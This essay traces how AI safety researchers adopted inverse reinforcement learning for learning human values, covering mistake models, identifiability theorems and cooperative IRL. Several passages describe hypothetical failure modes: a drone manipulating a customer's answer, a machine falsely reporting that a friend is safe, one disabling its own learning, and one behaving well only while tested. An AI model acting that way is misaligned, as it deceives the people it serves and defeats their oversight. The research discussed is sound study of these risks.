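Dewey's agent therefore plans before it has finished learning, and its plans take into account what it may still learn. This makes the rule for evidence very important. Suppose the drone accepts whatever the customer answers, and the office is closer, so a delivery there is worth 10 and a delivery to the house only 8. The drone then does best by talking the customer into answering "at work", if it can. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this kind of problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

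Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir had published four years earlier, would have fitted into Dewey's formula because it turns observed actions into probabilities over rewards. But none of the eight works in Dewey's reference list is about IRL. The only one by Russell is a textbook he co-wrote in 1995, before his first paper on IRL. Two others are by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. LessWrong compares Dewey's agent to AIXI.

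### Russell's suggestion

Russell had helped to invent IRL, but he doesn't seem to have offered it at first as a way to learn human values. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarizes his discussion with the charity evaluator about the risks of advanced AI. He thought it was unclear how to write down a utility function without risking unacceptable decisions. Teaching a machine by reinforcement doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to define when the machine gets its reward. He thought the only available model was child-rearing, and it was unclear whether any of its principles would work for machines. He also thought the subject lacked a technical framework, and suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two on a retreat creating one. The notes don't mention IRL, but they are a summary rather than a transcript, so the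 omission is only weak evidence that he wasn't yet thinking of it.

In November 2014 Russell posted a comment on the website Edge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Russell advised, summarised it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) as a call for researchers to rethink their goals. Russell pointed out that if a system optimises many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad. This comment doesn't mention IRL either.

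In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell called IRL "one possibility" for aligning machines with human values. His example is a domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. A robot with an English owner learns how desirable tea is instead.

Russell added that the robot does not learn to want coffee for itself. It has to work out how to satisfy its owner's preferences. In apprenticeship learning, the learner takes the expert's place, so it drives the car and collects the reward that the driver would have collected. A robot that took over its owner's reward in the same way would make coffee for itself. For Russell's robot, step 2 is a different problem from the one that Abbeel and Ng solved, because the owner is still there and acting.

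Russell didn't expect this to be easy, since people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. But he thought it was probably no harder in principle than learning how the rest of the world works. Companies would have good commercial reasons to solve it, and machines could share what they learned about the values that people have in common. There was also plenty of data, because most of what people have written or filmed shows human actions and what other people think of them. This evidence is much broader than what the early algorithms could use, since they assumed that the person they observed was acting well. An algorithm learning from a novel about a murder would need some way of knowing that most readers disapprove of the murder.

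In April 2015, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* quoted Russell as saying that he was working on where a machine could get an approximation of human values, and that IRL was "one answer". The most influential statement of the idea was probably *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the basis for an open letter that collected nearly 7,000 signatures. It argues that people can't write down a utility function that covers everything they care about. Even a body of law would not be enough, because legislators assume that people with ordinary values will interpret it flexibly. Machines would therefore have to acquire values while running, and IRL "may offer a viable approach". The article also mentions methods that make other assumptions about how people think, and methods that imitate how humans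 acquire ethical values.

Dewey had proposed value learners without IRL four years earlier, but was now a co-author of a text that recommended it. All three statements from 2015 are cautious and present IRL as one option among several. Russell was more confident in an undated set of slides on value alignment. He describes the function that IRL learns as a "succinct explanation" of what the other agent is doing, which recalls the argument of 2000, and adds that algorithms and theorems are "already in place". The best known of these theorems, from 2004, guaranteed performance close to the teacher's but did not guarantee recovery of the teacher's reward.

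### Soares and the hidden friend

Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied the risks of superintelligent AI. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) began with the difficulty of writing goals by hand. One proposal from 2001 was to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a powerful one that brings about as many of them as possible. Soares objected that the powerful system would mass-produce animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. The goal counts things that look happy, regardless of their size or moral importance, so the system would get the highest count by making the smallest and simplest puppets. Forbidding puppets wouldn't solve the problem, because the system would look for the next best way to raise the same count.

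Soares's alternative was to learn the goal from data. People can train a program to recognise cats in a video even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. A machine could similarly learn to rate outcomes from examples labelled as good or bad. Soares called this inductive value learning and gave several reasons why it might fail. The training examples might include happy and suffering people but no puppets, because nobody would think to label one. The machine might also predict that further training would lower its rating of the outcomes it currently rates highly, and remove the part of itself that learns.

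A third difficulty is that the labels may no longer refer to anything when the machine's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamond, and define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. It may conclude that no carbon exists and become indifferent to almost everything it could do. This problem can't arise in a corridor of three cells, because the set of states never changes.

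Soares introduces IRL when he turns from labelled examples to machines that model their operator and work out what the operator wants. He describes Ng and Russell's method as one in which an agent tries to "identify and maximize the reward function" of another agent, which covers both recovering the reward and planning with it. He then objects that existing versions of IRL do not capture the full problem, because a person's preferences may not be about what that person observes.

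In his example, an operator's friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and use the saved resources to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report believes the friend is safe in both cases and lives more comfortably in the second. Most people who knew the facts would not want the second outcome.

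In the MDPs of 2000 and 2004, the reward depends on the state itself. "Friend safe" and "friend abandoned" are different states, so the right reward can assign them different values, but it is hard to infer that reward from behaviour. If every report the operator has received was true, a reward for friends being safe and a reward for reports that friends are safe explain the operator's behaviour equally well. The corridor expert's behaviour was ambiguous in the same way, since several rewards fit it. This ambiguity does little harm when an apprentice only has to do what the operator would have done, but a machine that maximises the second reward has an incentive to report that friends are safe even when they aren't.

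Soares still thought that further work on IRL might be a good start. When a reader asked online whether he had covered the existing research on learning preferences, he answered that he hadn't really, and that the paper discussed IRL briefly.

Soares and Russell also seem to have disagreed about how accurate the learned values have to be. Russell told Quanta Magazine that the machine might still not understand some bits, but as long as it has the basics right, one should be able to show that it can't be very harmful. Soares relied on the thesis that value is fragile, which holds that getting one dimension wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all value. Neither had a proof. In his Edge essay, Russell admitted that nobody yet understood how much the danger from small errors in a machine's values would grow as its decision-making improved. An abstract for one of his research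 projects, which the Future of Life Institute published, lists this as a question to investigate.

Other researchers at MIRI soon treated value learning as a known problem. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, described it as the challenge of building AI systems that first learn human values and then act according to them. He credited the problem to Dewey and Soares, and listed IRL as one suggested solution. He complained that nobody had said what human values are. Economists and decision theorists usually represent them with a utility function, which records only what a person chooses, not why. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and it is unclear which of these wants a utility function should include. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, agreed that machines would have to learn what people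 want from examples, though the method they named there was ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Observe, infer, and do better

Paul Christiano, who had argued on Arbital that the 2004 method is a form of imitation, set out the safety version as a list of steps. The machine observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to those preferences. Christiano allows the machine to ask clarifying questions and doesn't require the preferences to take the form of a reward function. He considered this approach particularly promising, partly because people could start on it straight away. They could build systems that help users with small tasks and see whether the ability to infer goals kept up with the ability to act on them.

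The last of the three steps requires more than a robot apprentice had to do. Christiano wrote that IRL is clearly a powerful approach if the aim is to perform a task as well as an expert, but that in the long run people will want machines that make better decisions than any available expert. He expected the method to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company, mainly because the machine would have to identify which human decisions are mistakes.

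In 2018 Rohin Shah reposted Christiano's text in a series of articles on value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defined its title term, which Christiano had already used, as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. The function should capture "what humans care about", so that an AI that optimises it more capably than people do can make the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah noted that this is closely related to IRL, but that much IRL work aims to imitate humans, which could at best match human performance.

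Shah intended the definition as a thought experiment that assumes unlimited computing power and data, including what a person would do in any simulated environment, given false memories of the life that led there. These assumptions remove several practical problems, such as a machine acting on its estimate before the estimate is good enough. The remaining question is whether human behaviour determines the right utility function even in principle. Shah said he would argue that finding this function was difficult and probably the wrong goal.

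One reader objected that somebody with different memories might be a different person with different values, so the experiments would not all be measuring the same thing. Shah replied that anyone who believed this had a very good reason to think the search for a true human utility function was doomed. He was less worried by the objection that people have no utility function because their choices contradict each other. He argued that one could, in principle, rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. This is correct but not very helpful, since a reward of zero everywhere also makes any behaviour optimal. Another reader pointed out that somebody would still have to do the ranking, which would involve many difficult judgements.

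### How much did safety researchers borrow?

Soares, Sotala, and Russell and colleagues all cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which is the best evidence that they borrowed from IRL. Some people also worked on both subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* interviews a Berkeley doctoral student whose advisers were Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, the first author of the 2004 paper. Hadfield-Menell was working on robotics until his adviser came back from a sabbatical and started talking about value alignment. He doesn't name the adviser, but it was probably Russell, since the two then began to work on the theory together.

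The mathematics of AI, including the MDP, starts with a reward that comes from outside, and Hadfield-Menell says he came to see this as a bug in the theory. IRL was attractive because it treats the reward as something to find out. He and Russell developed it into cooperative IRL, in which the person knows the reward and the machine has to learn it from them.

Neither Soares nor Russell and colleagues cite Abbeel and Ng's paper, which combined recovering a reward and planning for it into a method with guarantees. The citations therefore don't show that safety researchers adopted apprenticeship learning. Ng and Russell had mentioned teaching machines as one use of IRL, but their algorithms mainly produced a reward. When Soares described their method as identifying and maximising a reward, he gave equal weight to maximising, which Ng and Russell had discussed much less.

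Safety researchers had another source for the second step. Shah says he is simply assuming that an AI maximises an explicit utility function. He adds that people often justify this assumption by AIXI and by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. If we already think of an intelligent machine as a maximiser but don't know what it should maximise, learning the utility function first is an obvious idea. Dewey reached it this way in 2011. LessWrong lists several older proposals for giving a machine human values, mostly from 2004 to 2010.

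Russell's own recollections don't settle the matter. In *AI and Uncertainty*, he recalls realizing in Paris that the purpose of AI was, in some sense, the overall quality of human experience, and that a machine would have to be uncertain about what people want in order to keep learning it. This idea about AI's purpose could have led him back to IRL, a method he already knew. That would fit the order of his public statements, since he described the problem in 2014 and suggested IRL in 2015.

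In these documents, safety researchers cite IRL from 2015 onwards, but Dewey had already described learning and maximising an unknown utility function without citing it. This suggests, but does not prove, that the general plan came from expected utility theory and that IRL then supplied a technical method for the learning part. Two groups who think of behaviour as the pursuit of a reward could easily arrive at the same two steps independently.

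It is also doubtful that many researchers ever intended to carry out the plan in its simplest form. In a discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, Shah wrote that he was annoyed at how often he had to deny it. He said that he and his colleagues at the Berkeley centre Russell founded were not planning to run IRL to get "the one true utility function", and weren't even investigating that. Another participant replied that Russell's articles and interviews gave exactly this impression, and quoted one from November 2018 in which machines have to "invert" human behaviour to learn the preferences behind it. Shah agreed that it sounded like the plan but did not think Russell meant that, since Russell's machines stay uncertain about the preferences while they act.

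### What changed on the way

Whatever its origin, the safety version makes very different assumptions from the algorithm of 2004.

| | Apprenticeship learning in 2004 | Ambitious value learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward depends on | features that a designer lists, such as 15 for highway driving | everything people care about |
| Environment | an MDP with known transition probabilities | the open world |
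| Evidence | demonstrations of one task | anything people do, in any situation |
| Target | earn about as much as the expert | do better than any human |
| Final check | a designer tests the policies and picks one | none in the definition, as the machine maximises the utility function itself |

The choice of features matters more when the machine is meant to outdo people. Suppose a city council spends ten million a year, half on roads and half on parks, and its residents value both. The learner's list of features includes roads, but nobody thought to include parks. An apprentice that has to match the council spends five million on roads and may or may not spend the rest on parks. A machine that maximises the learned reward spends all ten million on roads, which is Russell's point about extreme values. A list of features that is good enough for imitation can therefore be dangerous for a maximiser.

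A complete list may not exist, because new technology can raise questions that nobody has considered. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, up to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946 because otherwise every flight across the country would expose the airline to countless lawsuits for trespass. An observer who knew only that landowners claimed the air, and not why they wanted it, could not have predicted that most of them could give it up without losing much.

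*IRL in General Environments* notes that typical IRL algorithms assume a finite set of states and often leave open how a machine would turn raw observations into a record of human actions. In the driving simulator, the program received the position of every car and knew which manoeuvres were possible. A household robot gets video, and has to work out that a certain hand movement counts as pouring coffee and what else the person could have done. Ng and Russell's condition compares the expert's action with the alternatives, so a mistake about the alternatives leads to a mistake about the reward. If the corridor expert always goes right because something blocks the way left, the observer learns nothing about which cell the expert prefers.

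The change of target affects the theory most, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only for a learner that stays close to the expert's feature expectations. A machine meant to do much better than people has to move away from them, and then rewards that fit everything the expert did can favour different actions. Ambitious value learning therefore needs the right reward, or at least one that still gives good results under heavy optimisation, and the 2004 paper explicitly did not offer this.

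The person who picked a policy in the 2004 driving test could tell good driving from bad. A designer would find it much harder to judge a plan for running a city that no human could have devised, and Soares argued that tests alone would not be enough for a superintelligent machine anyway. Designers who forgot some aspect of value when training the machine will probably forget to test for it too. A machine that knows it is being observed and that its operators would disapprove of its goals may also behave well until the tests are over.

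In his essay for Edge, Russell suggests moving the human check earlier. If the machine is averse to risk and starts with a very wide range of ideas about what people might value, it should talk with us at length and read much of our history and literature before it does anything serious.

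## What if the human makes mistakes and the AI is meant to do better?

A machine that learns values from history and literature has to separate what people wanted from what they got wrong. Many rewards would fit people's behaviour even if they never erred, and when they do err, the reward that fits best may be one they would reject. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine that assumes people act optimally would have to conclude that the student wanted to miss it. A better explanation is that people tend to underestimate how long work takes. To find that explanation, the machine needs a mistake model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depart from what would best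 serve their goals.

### A complete record of behaviour is not enough

In 2015 Christiano isolated this problem with an idealisation much like the one in Shah's later thought experiment. The machine has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open.

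With the table, the machine can predict the person perfectly. If someone asks it to run a company, it can look up what the person would do and do the same, errors included. To do better, it has to overrule the entries that are errors, but the table doesn't mark them. That information has to come from the mistake model, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". Researchers usually improve a machine learning model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the machine imitate that person.

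In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but most people who know about addiction would still not want a machine to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

Most models of human mistakes in IRL are simple and usually treat people as "noisily rational", as Bayesian IRL does, with better actions more likely than worse ones. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a complicated mess of processes shaped by evolution. If we ask what the brain is optimising, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to maximise for them. He doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science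 might even show that the question has no well-defined answer.

One reader suggested that when a preference is unclear, the machine could instead protect the person's ability to choose. This might prevent some harm, but the machine would still have to recognise which preferences are unclear, and Bob's behaviour makes his look clear.

### Many planners, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, so it may produce a policy that is very bad at earning the reward. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

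In the corridor, suppose a person always goes right. Several pairs produce this behaviour:

| How the person plans | Reward in cells 1, 2, 3 | Best help for someone in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| perfectly | 0, 0, 1 | take them to cell 3 |
| as badly as possible | 0, 0, −1 | keep them out of cell 3 |
| as badly as possible | 1, 0, 0 | keep them in cell 1 |
| goes right whatever the reward is | anything | depends on the reward |

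Someone who wants to be in cell 1 but always plans as badly as possible leaves it at once and never returns. (From cell 3, left and right are equally bad for this person, so the planner has to break a tie.) The last row proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

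Observing the human in more environments doesn't solve this problem, although two suitable environments can reveal the reward of a faultless expert who randomises in a known way. If someone swaps the robot's controls, a perfect planner who wants cell 3 and a perfectly bad planner who wants to avoid it both press "left" everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ therefore always behaves like $(p, R)$, because the two minus signs cancel.

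Hedging can't protect a machine from large losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For every policy, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose the corridor's rewards can be anything from −1 to 1 and the machine starts in cell 1. The worst possible loss is 18, which occurs, for example, if the reward is (1, −1, −1) and the machine goes to cell 3 and stays there, collecting −8 when it could have collected 10. A machine that tosses a coin between staying in cell 1 and going to cell 3 loses up to 9, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

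### Why simplicity does not settle it

The theory that people always choose the worst action for their own goals sounds contrived. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts, and we might hope that this rule would pick out the right planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

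Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Other useless explanations are simpler still. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns the person's policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and assumes a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both programs contain the person's policy and a few extra lines. They are among the simplest explanations available, because running any pair that fits the person's behavior produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.

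The right explanation is probably longer, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

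Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part as a conjecture. The results about the simple pairs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation takes a single character. But the reversed pair alone is enough to make the rule fail, because a machine that can't tell a person's reward from its opposite can't safely maximise either.

People still manage to judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. A machine would need some of these assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to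 be.

### Writing the mistakes down

One reply is to model particular biases explicitly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. In its simplest form, a reward that is $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value. Someone who discounts this way prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as only 55. But they prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, because these count as 3.44 and 3.23, and then switch to preferring the 100 when the thirtieth day comes.

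In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop, and goes in. She is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program computes how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases is, given the person's route.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by one person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54 per cent (±7 points) chose the café, which is so close to an even split that it is weak evidence that the program reasons as people do. In a different test, 120 people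 who knew that the walker had preferred the café on earlier trips rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. That is better evidence that people use a mistake model when they interpret behaviour, though it doesn't show that their interpretations are right.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer has the right model of the person's mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer their preference.

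More recently, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) modelled the mistakes of people who are still learning a task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, an observer watches someone act badly at first and then improve. The improvement can mean that the person has "no regret", which roughly means that their average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero, or that their behaviour settles into the noisily rational pattern. In each case, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that other guarantees are impossible. The model covers mistakes that people grow out of with practice, which may not include Bob's smoking or Alice's weakness for donuts.

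### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody can list every human bias, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They needed extra assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Every version of their method assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumed that the observer already knew the reward for some tasks, and another assumed that the person was close to optimal.

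They tested the idea on simulated people in random 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some of these people planned optimally. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Within each type, some always took the action they judged best, and others chose with some randomness. The planner was a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm, and it learned from 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, they trained the planner on 7,000 of these and then used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the near-optimal version, they first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

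The table shows the share of the available reward that a perfect planner collected when it planned for the inferred reward. Each entry is an average over the six types of people in its column.

| How the learner modelled the person | People without randomness | People with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
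| Network, started near optimal and then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But a neural network only approximates planning, which reduced performance. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner collected 98.1 per cent, while the learned planners collected about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. The full results are less one-sided, because the exact planner collected as little as 9 per cent with some of the simulated people who chose randomly.

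The row with neither assumption is the clearest experimental support for Christiano's argument. Its network predicted people's actions in new grids better than any other method, but the reward it inferred was almost useless for planning. With optimal demonstrators, its predictions were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started near optimal.

In an interview with Shah about the work, Daniel Filan suggested creating tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, because they double the chance. This works for some laboratory tasks but doesn't provide known rewards for choosing a career or governing a city. Shah had come to think that the noisily rational model was a fairly reasonable choice, since it gives every action some probability and better actions more. He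 still expected it to treat systematic mistakes as things people want.

### How much harm does a small error do?

Models of human mistakes, whether explicit or learned, will be somewhat wrong. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. A machine will have to use an approximation, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward.

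Steinhardt and Evans show how a program can misjudge what a person values when it has the wrong model of her mistakes. In their simulation, a woman has nine days to do a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. An optimal agent would do the task at once or not at all. After six days, a program that assumes near-optimal behaviour therefore assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she does the task, the program attributes everything to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

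Long plans make this worse. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring work predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A theory that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong can easily score lower, so a program that selects for accurate prediction may reject it.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the observer's model of human mistakes are harmless. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and fits a reward using one mistake model, while the person behaves according to another. The error is harmless if the fitted reward always has the same best policies as the true one.

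If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any error is harmful. Ramachandran and Amir's noisily rational model works despite many more errors. It identifies the best policies correctly if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the most likely actions in each state are the best ones. Someone who wants cell 3 could go right 60 per cent of the time in cell 1 and 95 per cent of the time in cell 3, and the observer would still work out that going right is best. The procrastinator doesn't meet this condition, because on most days her most likely action is to wait. If the fitted reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how random the person is.

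None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee similar best policies, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would lead to them. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance can be at least 0.5, which means that the two rewards are almost unrelated.

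For example, suppose the observer of the corridor believes the discount factor is 0.9, but the person and the robot both use 0.91. The reward (0, 0, 1) and the same reward with shaping added, such as a potential of −1,000 in cell 1, both explain why the person always goes right. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping is worth 1,000 to a robot in cell 1 whether it leaves or stays, so only the reward in cell 3 affects its choice and it goes right. At 0.91, leaving is still worth 1,000 but staying forever is worth about 1,111. The difference outweighs the reward in cell 3, so the robot stays in cell 1.

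Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Suppose a noisily rational person has a reward of 0.001 in cell 3 and none elsewhere, and the confidence parameter is 1. In cell 3 this person goes right about 50.02 per cent of the time. A person with a reward of −0.001 there instead goes right about 49.98 per cent of the time. These two people want opposite things, but it would take millions of observations to tell them apart.

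These are worst cases, and some of them matter less than they seem. The person with a reward of 0.001 hardly cares where they end up, but the error still counts in full because the distance doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. An observer who knows that rewards are small numbers attached to cells would never choose a reward with a potential of −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards in advance could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. They conclude that people should use IRL cautiously and check the learned rewards carefully. The theorems don't show how often errors of this size would occur with real people.

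### Evidence from outside behaviour

If an observer can't tell goals from mistakes by behaviour alone, other evidence might help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision-maker. In their example, a different Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. An observer who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which it was, but would still have to know what each step meant, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

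Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices are closer to their values when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. A machine could then learn from those choices and give less weight to hasty ones. This requires an assumption about when people make fewer mistakes, instead of a list of the mistakes. Turning the idea into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult.

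De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. Most people have never found a scorpion in their bedroom, so their behaviour gives no direct evidence of how they would feel about one. We can still predict that they wouldn't want one there, because they value their health. Similarly, someone who values not having the flu, and believes that a vaccine helps, will value the vaccine. If flu is worth −100 to them and they believe the vaccine cuts their risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the vaccine is worth 10. With ordinary IRL, we might conclude from the vaccination that they enjoy being vaccinated. A program that represented the reasons behind a value could also infer how they value avoiding flu, and perhaps avoiding disasters that have never happened.

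The proposal could fill in many values that people never get to demonstrate, but de Font-Reaulx supports it with examples and a formula, and reports no experiments. It also depends on knowing what people believe, and their beliefs may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for a smoker who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health.

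## Should the AI finish learning the reward before it acts?

A machine that can't tell whether a smoker understands the risks could ask. The recover-then-plan structure doesn't allow this, because the machine finishes learning the reward before it does anything. Russell and Abbeel, who had both helped to create this structure, proposed a different one with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

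### What was wrong with the two steps

They had two complaints about the recover-then-plan structure. The first, which Russell had already illustrated with coffee, is that the robot shouldn't take the human's reward as its own. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. Learning about that reward then only makes the robot better at maximising it for the human.

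The second complaint is that people teach poorly when they act as if they were alone. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try, even if the first cup is undrinkable. The robot might ask what a button does. All of this slows down the coffee-making, so an algorithm that expects efficient behaviour can't interpret it properly.

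### A game in which only one player knows the reward

Cooperative IRL is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It works like an MDP, except that both players act and the next state depends on both actions. The reward is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two actions and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players receive the same reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to add teaching and learning as separate goals.

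Finding the pair of policies with the best possible outcome is usually far harder than planning for one agent, because each player has to reason about what the other has seen. In this game $\theta$ is the only private information, so an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$ can plan for both players. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a list with one action for each possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for the true $\theta$, and the coordinator learns about $\theta$ from seeing that action.

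The coordinator is a single agent with some hidden information, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so a corridor with three cells and five possible rewards has 15 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for the rewards, so the robot needn't remember the whole history. The problem can still be very hard to solve, because even with two actions and five possible rewards, the coordinator has 32 lists to choose from. Real people don't follow lists from a coordinator, so the calculation gives an upper limit on what a human and a robot can achieve together.

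### Paperclips and staples

Apprenticeship learning can be treated as a two-phase version of this game. The human and the robot take turns in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase.

The robot learns nothing more about the reward in the deployment phase, so it does best by planning for the mean of its remaining candidate rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir had found for Bayesian IRL. If the human acts as an expert and ignores the robot, the robot should therefore recover and then plan, using IRL to infer a distribution over rewards before deployment and then planning for its mean. However, the human can do better than to teach this way.

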